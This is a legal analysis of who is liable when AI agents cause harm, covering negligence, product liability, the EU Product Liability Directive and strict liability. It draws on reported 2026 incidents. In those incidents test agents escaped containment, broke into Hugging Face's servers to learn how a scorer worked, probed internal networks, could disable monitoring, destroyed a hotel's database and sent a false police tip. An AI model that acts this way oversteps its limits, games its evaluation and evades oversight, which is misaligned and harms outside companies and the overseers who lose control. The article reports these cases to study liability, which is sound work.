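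The main objection to holding an AI agent itself liable is that this could shield its developer. A developer might give each agent a separate legal identity and very little money, then tell victims to sue the agent. Companies already use poorly funded subsidiaries in a similar way. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that liability cannot deter an AI agent, so a judgment against one would also do little to prevent further harm.

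The legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan raises a related objection to making AI agents legal persons, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). The law has long given legal personality to corporations, Hindu idols and even rivers, but all of them act through human officeholders, whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent can act without anyone in that role. Legal personality would give the victim a defendant, but not a human who has to explain what happened.

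Supporters can answer that a statute could avoid the shield by keeping the developer liable alongside its AI system, just as an employee's liability doesn't release the employer. Even then, the bouncer rule might excuse a developer whose model pursued a goal of its own, unless the statute also changed that rule.

Gervais and Nay conclude that attributing AI conduct to people and companies achieves the practical aims of legal personhood without making the system a legal person. That approach seems better for the incidents of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all identified themselves as the developers involved, so the victims do not need a new kind of defendant. A legislature that took this approach would still have to decide whether a developer should pay only when it was careless or whenever its agent causes harm.

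## Negligence and what the developer should have foreseen

Under current US law, an injured outsider would probably have to prove that the developer was negligent in how it tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its system. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. Proving negligence requires showing duty, breach, causation and a kind of harm that the law compensates. Hugging Face, whose systems an agent entered during a test, has no plans to sue, but its case shows how each element would apply to an outsider in that position.

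### Duty

A company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, as Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, a 2024 Lawfare article. The duty doesn't depend on a contract, and it covers developing and storing a model as well as releasing it. OpenAI could not avoid this duty on the grounds that the agents were still in a test.

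The judge decides whether the developer owed the claimant a duty of care and can dismiss the case if there was none, often before the claimant has seen the developer's records. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard dislodged a passenger's package of fireworks, and the explosion injured a woman some distance away. New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen the danger to her.

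*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) reports that most states still consider foreseeability when deciding whether a defendant owed a duty of care, and that most of those examine the particular claimant's risk or injury. Arizona and Wisconsin leave foreseeability to the jury at later stages. California's Supreme Court tells judges to look at the general category of conduct and the kind of harm it tends to cause, which would help Hugging Face.

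### The kind of harm and the chain of events

In the Hugging Face incident, agents given impossible exercises set up a message board, worried about a check that OpenAI had never implemented, and attacked another company to find out how the scorer worked. Hardly anyone could have predicted that sequence. But the same events can be described more generally. OpenAI ran agents skilled at breaking into computers, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that earlier agents had escaped, and the agents broke into another company's computers. A court might find the harm unforeseeable under the detailed description, but probably not under the general one.

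When deciding whether a defendant was careless, courts usually prefer the general description. Abungu repeats legal scholar Jonathan Cardi's example of two friends who get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers.

Courts examine the actual injury in more detail when they decide whether it was closely enough connected to the careless act. A claim can fail here because the type of injury was unforeseeable, the chain of events was too unexpected, or the claimant was outside the group at risk. But some courts have accepted very strange chains of events. In *Bunting v. Hogsett*, a collision sent a railway engine around a circular track until it crashed again and hurt a passenger, and the court held that the injury was foreseeable.

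Choi (2024) applies the same approach to AI in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*. He writes that the precise manner of injury doesn't matter if the developer should have foreseen the general nature of the harm. Weil and Herbosch take similar views, but van der Merwe and colleagues warn that nobody knows how courts will decide.

A developer can fairly object that some descriptions of the harm are too general. If foreseeing that an AI system might do some kind of harm were enough, every accident would be foreseeable. An intrusion by an agent built to find intrusions is a much more specific harm. The false report to the Philadelphia police would be a harder case, because a developer worried about hacking might never have considered false tips about a murder.

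Abungu would relax the foreseeability requirement because developers choose to build systems they can't predict. He argues that they could use simpler, more transparent methods but prefer accuracy and efficiency. He wants judges deciding whether a developer owed a duty of care to accept that autonomous agents may foreseeably injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse.

The alternatives he names include decision trees and shallow neural networks, which could not do a modern agent's work, and this weakens the argument. It works better for choices a developer could realistically have made differently, such as training a model to be persistent or leaving out instructions to stay within bounds. The proposal also covers only personal injury, so it would not help a company whose computers an agent had entered.

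### What earlier incidents change

Courts judge a defendant by what it knew or should have known at the time, so the date of an incident can matter as much as its details. Calo told AFP that OpenAI could rely on the lack of precedent if somebody sued it over the Hugging Face incident, but that later defendants could not. He said that proving a company could have anticipated such an incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

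OpenAI may have less of this advantage than Calo suggests. By July, it knew that its agents had reached the internet and probed its internal network. It could answer that it did not yet know of any attack on an outsider. However, an agent had broken into the Australian Medicare portal on 18 June, and OpenAI did not find the intrusion until August. A claimant could argue that a reasonable developer would have found it sooner.

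California's complaint also alleges that OpenAI had spoken of the risk of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, CBS News reports. This is fairly weak evidence by itself, because a general warning about a technology is little indication of how dangerous a particular test is. METR found that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the means and motive to start a small rogue deployment, which is closer to what happened.

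Competitors' disclosures are also evidence of what a developer should have foreseen, but only once the developer could have learned of them. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists four cases in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real systems and reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May. Anthropic and Google disclosed these cases after the attack on Hugging Face. The disclosures therefore can't show what OpenAI should have known in July, but they can be used against any developer that ran a similar test in the autumn.

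OpenAI has also made it harder to defend itself in any later case. In August it wrote that agents without proper safeguards could now "take dangerous actions that no human directed", according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). California alleges that when an agent queried an outside chatbot in September, OpenAI detected this within minutes but the run continued for another two hours, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If that agent had harmed an outsider, OpenAI would have struggled to argue that the escape was unforeseeable.

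### Breach and the Hand formula

A company that foresees a risk doesn't have to remove it at any price. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand considered whether the owner of a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor should have kept an attendant aboard. He compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Under his formula, a company owes a precaution when

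**B < P × L**

Suppose a developer plans a hacking test that uses $1.25 million of computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, so continuous monitoring would cost about $250,000. Suppose also that an intrusion into an outsider's systems would cause a $20 million loss, and that monitoring would always prevent it. Apart from OpenAI's 20%, these figures and the probabilities in the table are invented.

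| Probability of an intrusion without monitoring | Expected loss (P × L) | Does the developer owe monitoring at $250,000? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $100,000 | No |
| 1.25% | $250,000 | Break-even |
| 2% | $400,000 | Yes |
| Uncertain: a 90% chance that it is 0.5% and a 10% chance that it is 20% | $490,000 | Yes |

The last row describes a developer that thinks the risk is probably small but might have badly misjudged its model. Its average estimate of 2.45% is high enough to justify monitoring, even though its best guess of 0.5% is not. Uncertainty about a new model can therefore be a reason to take more care.

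The result also depends on how well the precaution works. If monitoring stopped only half of all intrusions, then at a probability of 2% it would save $200,000 on average, and the developer would have no duty to monitor. But a claimant can choose which missing precaution to complain about. OpenAI could probably have removed the exercises that no model had solved, or given each run its own login, for much less than it would cost to monitor everything.

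The probability can also change during a test. Once OpenAI's staff confirmed on 27 June that agents were probing the internal network, the chance of a serious escape was much higher than it had seemed at the start. A pause would have wasted some time and computing power, so continuing the test is probably harder to defend than starting it.

Juries normally weigh these factors without doing the arithmetic. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* lists them as the foreseeable risks, the gravity of the potential harm and the burden of adequate safeguards. For a new kind of test, experts on each side could defend very different values of P, the probability of harm.

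### Industry custom and published promises

Jurors also need some idea of what a careful developer does. Lawyers have struggled to bring negligence claims against software makers because the standard of care is hard to define, according to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. Courts often look to industry custom, but a company can follow custom and still be negligent. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 tugboat case that Hand also decided. The tugs had no working radios to receive storm warnings and lost two barges in bad weather. Few tug operators supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owner liable.

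OpenAI's response to California, that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge, could therefore both help and hurt its defence. The response suggests that OpenAI was no worse than its competitors, but also that the whole industry knows about the problem.

Choi thinks a custom-based standard, like the one for doctors, might suit AI better while methods are changing quickly. Developers could then follow different schools of thought, and courts would hold them liable only for clear departures from accepted practice. This would give companies more certainty. But only a few companies train the most capable models, so those few would largely write their own standard and would have little reason to make it demanding.

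A published safety framework is evidence of what a company itself considered reasonable. If the company breaks its own rule, a jury may infer carelessness, although the breach isn't automatic proof. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covered internal models only "in some cases", so Hugging Face might struggle to find a rule that OpenAI broke. Because these frameworks can be used as evidence, a developer that fears lawsuits has a reason to keep its promises vague.

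Ramakrishnan would give more weight to developers' promises to governments. Many developers have voluntarily committed to guard against models that behave in criminal or similarly harmful ways, and he argues that they should not be able to deny that they owe that care. He concedes that this stretches the usual rule against going back on one's word, since victims could rarely show that they relied on the promise.

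### Internal checks as evidence

A developer's internal records can help either side. A risk assessment shows both that the company took a danger seriously and that it knew about the danger. The alert on 27 June is evidence that OpenAI monitored its network, but also that staff had a warning two weeks before agents entered Hugging Face. The same will be true of the new dissent reports. A report is good evidence of care if managers fix the weakness it identifies, but if they overrule it and the weakness leads to an intrusion, a claimant's lawyer will use it to show the jury that they had been warned.

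California already uses OpenAI's publications in this way. According to the Associated Press, the state's complaint cites the company's October disclosure that agents could disable monitoring and a later research report that found more capable models are harder to supervise.

Ramakrishnan finds it especially disturbing that liability can discourage developers from investigating new risks, because society relies heavily on developers to discover them.

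Negligence law partly counters this incentive, because a company is also responsible for what it should have known. Choi says a developer could not excuse itself by pleading ignorance of a commonly used technique. So a company gains little by refusing to monitor its tests if its competitors monitor theirs. But the reasonable developer doesn't have to adopt research that is not yet well established, so a company may still gain by not looking for a danger that nobody has described.

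Under US rules of evidence, a claimant generally can't use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, so OpenAI's new barriers would not count against it for that purpose. But if OpenAI claimed that such barriers had been impractical in July, a court could let the jury hear about them. The rule does not necessarily protect the investigation that led to a repair. Ramakrishnan concludes that lawsuits are not enough, and that government bodies or independent experts need the power to ensure that developers investigate properly.

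### Causation and shared fault

The claimant must show that reasonable care would probably have prevented the harm. OpenAI has made this easier by saying that its present monitoring would have caught the agents in time. It could reply that it built that monitoring with hindsight. It could also say that an alert might not have stopped the test, just as one did not on 27 June, but that defence would rely on another failure.

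The model's independence is unlikely to break the chain of causation between the developer and the harm. Choi finds it much less persuasive to treat the model as a separate actor that comes between them. He says the developer probably remains responsible for releasing a volatile system without proper controls, even if the model's behaviour was unpredictable.

Other people's mistakes may reduce what a developer owes. IBTimes UK reports that Hugging Face found two flaws in its own dataset processor. One exposed local files, including credentials, and the other let the agents run code on a live server. California juries divide fault by percentage. To use invented figures again, if Hugging Face had lost $10 million and a jury found it 20% at fault, it would recover $8 million.

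An outsider whose systems were breached in the test that Irregular, a contractor, misconfigured could sue both Irregular and Meta, and each could blame the other. One expert quoted by The Indian Express compared this to a homeowner suing a shop over a faulty product, and the shop then pursuing the manufacturer. Ramakrishnan supports holding a commercial testing firm liable if it fails badly enough, but suggests that non-profit testers might deserve immunity.

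### When the loss is only financial

The last element could be the hardest for Hugging Face. Negligence law mainly protects people from bodily injury and property damage. It also covers financial losses that result from either, such as a victim's lost wages. But courts often reject claims for "pure" economic loss, partly because one careless act can cost a huge number of people money.

In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly prepared an audit report for a client. A lender that relied on the report lost money but could not recover it in negligence, because it had no special relationship with the accountants. California's Supreme Court applied a similar rule in 2019, when it rejected claims by businesses that lost income because of a huge gas leak nearby but suffered no injury or property damage.

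Ramakrishnan illustrates the rule with a stock trader who also trains parrots. One parrot escapes and starts saying clever things about the market, and a listener loses money by following its advice. The listener has no claim, even if the trainer should have foreseen the loss. A developer whose agent defrauds a stranger is in much the same legal position, a result Ramakrishnan considers plainly wrong.

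Much of Hugging Face's loss is probably of this kind. It had to investigate the attack, replace credentials and reassure customers. The agents copied data and ran code on its servers, but nobody has reported broken machines. Hugging Face could argue that its servers and data are property and that the agents interfered with them. The hotel company in the invented case would have a better claim because the agent destroyed its database, but courts do not always treat data as property.

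Choi notes that a minority of courts allow claims for pure economic loss if they can limit who may sue to an identifiable group, and that data-breach cases have become an exception to the rule against such claims. The data-breach cases might help Hugging Face's users more than Hugging Face itself, because they usually concern people whose personal information a company failed to protect. But Hugging Face says that agents accessed only five customer datasets, so few users may have grounds to sue.

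Ramakrishnan proposes a new duty for developers to take reasonable care not to create agents that do things which would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a human did them. This duty would cover a break-in without making every developer liable whenever its product costs somebody money. He considers it a modest extension of existing law, but until courts accept it, a clearly careless developer could still owe an outsider little or nothing in negligence.

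### Evidence in the developer's hands

Victims can usually prove part of what happened from their own records. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents, according to IBTimes UK. But its records can't show what OpenAI's staff knew, which precautions they considered or why they let the test continue. IBTimes UK also reports that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control when California filed its suit, but had described more than 80 to investigators.

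In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through discovery. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, says in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that the state's case might produce a fuller account of what happened. But a company can avoid airing the evidence publicly by settling before trial. An individual claimant may also be unable to afford to have the evidence analyzed, since even METR's investigators needed AI tools to get through the transcripts.

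Ramakrishnan proposes borrowing a "malfunction doctrine" from product liability for US negligence claims. A claimant could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model did something closely resembling a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly failed to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect. The developer would then have a strong reason to produce its logs to show that it had taken reasonable care.

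## Liability without fault for defective products and dangerous activities

Ramakrishnan would borrow the malfunction doctrine from product liability, which is often strict. US courts also impose strict liability for unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. Under either rule, an injured outsider would not have to find somebody's mistake in a developer's records. But product liability developed around goods that companies sell, and most of the activity in the attack on Hugging Face came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

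### What makes a design defective

A product can have a manufacturing defect, a design defect or inadequate warnings. A manufacturing defect means that one item differs from what its maker intended, such as a cracked bottle. Courts usually find such a defect by comparing the item with the maker's specifications or with others from the same production line. This would be hard to prove for an AI agent, even one that acts against its developer's wishes, because every copy of a model has identical weights. Warnings protect people who can read them before using the product, so they would not have protected Hugging Face. An outsider's best argument is therefore that the design is defective.

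US courts use two tests to decide whether a product's design is defective. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-benefit test, it is defective if the dangers of the design outweigh its advantages, which usually depends on whether the manufacturer could have adopted a safer design at reasonable cost. Many states require the claimant to identify that safer design.

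California lets a claimant rely on either test. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the state's Supreme Court also shifted part of the burden of proof to the manufacturer. Once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors may judge the design with hindsight, so what the manufacturer knew at the time matters less. These are the main advantages over a negligence claim, because the weighing of risks and precautions is otherwise much the same.

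The consumer-expectations test may be of limited use against AI developers. The California Supreme Court held in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) that the test suits only cases in which ordinary users can judge a product's safety from everyday experience. Most people would expect an office assistant not to wipe a hotel's database, but they have no everyday experience of hundreds of agents sharing notes during a hacking test.

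Claimants in the chatbot cases plead both tests. The parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, allege that ChatGPT was less safe than consumers expect and that its risks outweighed its benefits. According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), the safer designs the parents propose include ending conversations about self-harm and doing more to get help to users in crisis.

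Another family uses OpenAI's own rules to argue that a safer design was feasible. The parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT drew up a plan for her to stop taking her medication. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that their complaint cites the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for its models. Users cannot override its rule against reproducing copyrighted text, and the family says OpenAI could have set an equally firm limit on prescription advice. The allegations are unproven, and OpenAI says Wan used a model it has since discontinued.

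Hugging Face could similarly argue that a safer design existed. In some settings, OpenAI's models were far less likely to attack systems outside the task when they had the instructions and software from its commercial products, which is unusually good evidence for this claim. OpenAI could reply that this design would have defeated the purpose of the test.

### Whether an AI model is a product

These rules help a claimant only if the model is a product. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, an article on social media, describes the doctrine as covering tangible products but not services, and argues that California should extend it to the features of online platforms. Courts have also been reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became gravely ill after relying on a book about wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court rejected their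 product claim because the danger lay in the book's ideas, though it suggested that software might count as a product.

Ayanian writes in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that courts have typically viewed software as a service. But the case he cites for this is a 1984 California dispute over taxing programs on punch cards. A court could easily treat software as a service for tax purposes and as a product when it injures someone.

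The leading AI ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app on which users talk to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing in part that product liability does not apply to services or to intangible content and ideas.

Judge Anne Conway let the product claims over Character.AI proceed, treating it as a product for claims that "arise from defects in the Character A.I. app rather than ideas or expressions" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) describes two earlier decisions that Conway compared. In one, a mother alleged that the video game *Mortal Kombat* had inspired a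 player to stab her son, and the court found no product because the harm came from the game's expressive ideas. In the other, a person hit by a Lyft driver could bring a product claim because it arose from a defect in the ride-hailing app.

Her distinction should make it easier to sue over an agent than over a chatbot. A chatbot usually harms people through what it tells them, so its developer can argue that the claim is about speech. An agent can harm another company directly by running commands on its server. The claimant in the Lyft case was also much like an outsider injured by an agent, because somebody else was using the app. California has allowed bystanders to bring product claims since *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969).

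Conway also refused to dismiss the claim that Google was liable as a component manufacturer. Garcia had alleged that Google contributed technology to Character.AI and took a substantial part in integrating its models. If other courts agree, a developer could be liable for a model that another company built into its own agent, provided the model itself was defective or the developer took a substantial part in the integration.

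But *Garcia* is a weak precedent. Conway assumed that the alleged facts were true, as judges do when deciding whether to dismiss a case, and other courts don't have to follow her. She refused to allow an early appeal, and the parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026, so neither a jury nor an appeals court examined the question. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes a trend towards asking whether a particular design behaves like something that product law already regulates. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* is more cautious, noting that courts have not adopted any general theory of what makes an AI system defective. Both can be right, since a judge can allow a claim to proceed without saying what the claimant must eventually prove.

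### The ChatGPT cases

California's courts may provide a more authoritative answer. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). OpenAI supported coordination, while the claimants in two of the cases opposed it. The complaints in the petition concern ChatGPT's persistent memory, human-like mannerisms, tendency to flatter users and constant availability. Because these are design features, the claimants have a better chance of avoiding the objection that they are suing over words.

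*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026) reports that the group of cases before Judge Ethan Schulman had grown to 33 by 1 December. A central question was still whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI says, a service. In the case over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, the company has also argued that his misuse of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

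OpenAI made the same argument about products in federal court in November, when it asked a judge in California to dismiss 41 lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) says the company described ChatGPT as a dynamic online service rather than a static, tangible product. On 17 December, the judge will hear separate motions on moving the case to Canada and unsealing records.

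OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss claims over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI argues ChatGPT is not a product. The claimants amended their complaints, and OpenAI asked for dismissal again in November, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

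The argument that ChatGPT constantly changes has some force, because a claimant must identify the design that caused the injury. It is much weaker for a research model with fixed weights, and weaker still for a model that people can download and run themselves. Companies' descriptions of their own systems may also count against them. Rinkerman notes that the complaint by Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the Florida shooting, relies partly on OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a product. California's Attorney General similarly accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing a dangerous "product" without supervision, according to TV3's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*. But calling a system a product in an advertisement or complaint doesn't make it one in law. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would settle the question by statute.

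Claimants may not need to prove that an AI system is a product, because negligence applies to services as well as products. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in how they designed features that harmed young users.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

EU Directive 2024/2853 treats software as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or a company hosts it remotely. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under a 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software.

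Only individuals can claim. They need not have bought or used the product, and an insurer that has compensated an individual may take over the claim. The directive covers the following losses:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data, unless the data are used for professional purposes

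A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, any ability of the product to keep learning after release. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for behaviour that causes harm. This is close to a rejection of Matthias's claim that there is a responsibility gap, at least for compensation.

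Suppose a family buys an agent in 2027 to tidy its computer, and the agent erases ten years of photographs. The family must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. If it shows that its claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court can also require the developer to present this evidence in an understandable form, which could be important when the evidence is thousands of pages of an agent's reasoning.

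The court must presume that the agent was defective if any of these conditions applies:

- The developer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The family shows that the agent did not meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of damage.
- The family shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

When the technology is so complicated that the family faces excessive difficulty in proving its case despite the disclosure, the court will also presume a defect, or the causal link, if the family shows that it is likely. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. If the family wins, it can recover the cost of restoring the photographs, but compensation for their sentimental value depends on national law.

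A developer can avoid liability by showing that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, or that the defect probably did not exist when it did so. The timing defence doesn't work if the defect came from software or updates that remained under the developer's control, so a company that hosts a model and keeps changing it cannot rely on the state of the first version. A developer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific knowledge available at the time, regardless of what the company itself knew, but countries may restrict or remove this defence. The injured person's own carelessness can reduce the award, but a third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce what the developer owes the injured person.

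National parliaments have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The German cabinet approved its bill in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, claimants there ordinarily cannot enforce the directive against a private company. Courts there must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and claimants may be able to seek compensation from the state for the delay.

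### The directive that the Commission withdrew

The European Commission had proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have applied to fault-based claims by companies as well as individuals. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, they could also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system to produce the harmful output, but the claimant would still have had to establish the fault.

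In its February 2025 work programme, the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among legislators, and would consider whether to propose something else. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, called the withdrawal a strategic mistake. Some critics had argued that the proposal was unnecessary so soon after the AI Act and the new product rules. That argument is persuasive for the family with the lost photographs, but not for companies, which cannot use the product directive and still depend on national fault rules that vary by country.

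### Hugging Face's position under both regimes

The table applies US product liability and the new directive to the July attack. No court has considered these questions.

| Question | US product liability | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model a product? | Disputed | Yes, as software |
| Did OpenAI put it on the market? | Not the research model; GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale but ran without some of its safeguards | The same difficulty, unless internal use in the EU counts |
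| Can a company claim? | Yes | No |
| Does the loss qualify? | Doubtful if it is purely financial | No, because Hugging Face used its systems and data professionally |
| Do the rules cover July 2026? | Yes | No |

Even a claimant with physical damage could lose, because OpenAI kept the research model for its own staff and so may never have placed it on the market. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), the case that established strict product liability in California, the court applied it to an article that a manufacturer "places on the market". Courts have since included leased goods and free samples, but somebody outside the company normally has to receive the product.

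Hugging Face could reply that the reasons for strict liability still apply, because OpenAI controlled the danger and could spread the cost of accidents across its business. But that reasoning would cover almost any risky equipment a company uses, and courts have not generally extended product liability that far. A claim based on GPT-5.6 Sol would avoid part of the problem, because OpenAI sold that model. OpenAI would then argue that the version in the test differed from the one it sold, much as a car with its speed limiter removed for the test track differs from the one customers buy.

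The EU rules on internal use are broader. The directive counts someone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer, and "putting into service" can mean the first use in the EU of a product that nobody has sold. A developer that uses an unreleased agent to run its business in Dublin might therefore be liable if the agent damaged a private person's property. The developer could object that testing a model is part of developing it and doesn't count as putting it into service. If the test ran entirely outside the EU, the claimant would also struggle to show that the product was used in the EU.

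Even under the new rules, Hugging Face's users could expect little compensation. The agents copied private files, but copying a file neither destroys nor corrupts it, and according to the directive's preamble, a privacy violation does not by itself lead to liability. The hotel company in the invented case would do no better in Europe. An agent destroyed its database, which is much clearer damage, but the company used the data for business, and the directive does not cover the loss of such data.

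### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

A company can avoid product liability by keeping a model off the market, but a claim about a dangerous activity doesn't require a product. The rule on dangerous activities comes from *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), an English case in which water from a mill owner's reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had to pay although nobody proved he had been careless. US courts apply the same idea to activities such as blasting and storing explosives.

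A judge decides whether an activity qualifies. Many courts use six factors from the Second Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute:

- how likely the activity is to cause harm
- how serious the harm is likely to be
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk
- how common the activity is
- whether its location is suitable
- whether its value to the community outweighs its danger

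The institute's Third Restatement has a shorter test. The activity must be uncommon and must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil argued that courts should treat training and deploying the most advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous. Developers do not know how to make such systems reliably behave as intended, so even careful companies expose other people to serious risks. Negligence law leaves victims to bear that remaining risk. Courts in negligence cases also tend to examine individual precautions and seldom ask whether a company should have carried out the activity at all.

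Suppose, to use invented figures, that a hacking test costs $1.5 million, including monitoring, and its results are worth $1.6 million to the developer. Even with all reasonable precautions, there is a 1% chance of an intrusion that would cost an outsider $20 million, so the outsider's expected loss is $200,000.

| | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the test to the developer | $1.6 million | $1.6 million |
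| Cost of the test | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Expected compensation to outsiders | $0 | $200,000 |
| Developer's expected gain or loss | $100,000 gain | $100,000 loss |

Under negligence, the developer runs the test because, having taken reasonable care, it would owe nothing for an intrusion. Under strict liability, it would drop the test or find a safer way to run it. If nobody else benefits from the results, strict liability leads to the better outcome, because the test's total costs exceed its benefits by $100,000.

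### Whether care could have prevented the attack

Strict liability makes most sense when care isn't enough to prevent harm, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether AI developers are in that position. The September escape happened after OpenAI had tightened its controls, which supports the view that developers cannot yet contain these systems reliably. But if OpenAI is right that its present monitoring would have caught the July agents in time, better care could have prevented their attack.

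A federal appeals court faced a similar problem in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), after a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability because the leak seemed to result from carelessness, which negligence law could deter. By the same reasoning, stronger proof that OpenAI was careless would weaken the argument that its tests are dangerous even with care. Hugging Face could plead both negligence and strict liability and let the court choose, but it could not rely equally on the same evidence for each.

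Article 2050 of the Italian Civil Code offers a way round this problem. Anyone who causes harm through a dangerous activity must compensate the victim unless they prove they took every suitable measure to prevent it. The victim doesn't have to show which precaution was missing, and a developer that has been extremely careful can still defend itself.

The Third Restatement's physical harm requirement is another obstacle in the United States. Agents that can take over servers might disable a hospital or damage industrial equipment, but the known incidents have mostly involved data and credentials. A judge would have to decide how much weight to give harms that experts foresee but that have not yet occurred. Even if the activity qualified as abnormally dangerous, Hugging Face would still have to show a kind of loss that the law compensates.

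### Usefulness, common use and the effect on research

The Second Restatement gives some support to Calo's prediction that courts will spare AI makers from strict liability if they see AI as socially useful, because it lets judges weigh an activity's value to the community. The Third Restatement leaves social value out of its test. Courts also hold companies strictly liable for blasting, even though it is useful. Strict liability doesn't ban an activity, and a company that profits from the activity can pay for the damage. Usefulness is a better objection when most of the benefit goes to people who don't pay the developer, since the developer may then give up work that is worth more to society than it costs.

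Developers can also say that AI is in common use. OpenAI claimed more than 700 million weekly ChatGPT users in August 2025, according to the petition filed with San Francisco Superior Court. An advocate of strict liability would answer that very few companies train the most advanced models or have them attack software in tests. That answer finds support in *Luthringer v. Moore* (1948), where California's Supreme Court held a fumigator strictly liable after cyanide gas escaped through a building and injured someone. The court reasoned that only a few specialists did such work, however many people benefited from it.

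The number of operators doesn't always determine whether an activity is common, however. The Third Restatement's commentary treats electricity lines as common because they run through the whole community, even if only one company operates them. Everyday chatbots and office agents may become common in the same way. A test in which agents try to break into software with safeguards off is much more like fumigation. Courts could therefore apply strict liability to such tests without extending it to every AI service.

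But the strongest of the three objections is that applying strict liability only to tests could discourage safety research, since exercises like ExploitGym are partly a safety measure. If a developer paid for every accident in testing but only for careless mistakes after release, it might test less and discover the danger when customers already had the model. One answer is to apply strict liability to a dangerous capability both before and after release, so that skipping a test would not reduce the developer's liability for what the model later did. A government could also help pay for tests whose results benefit the public.

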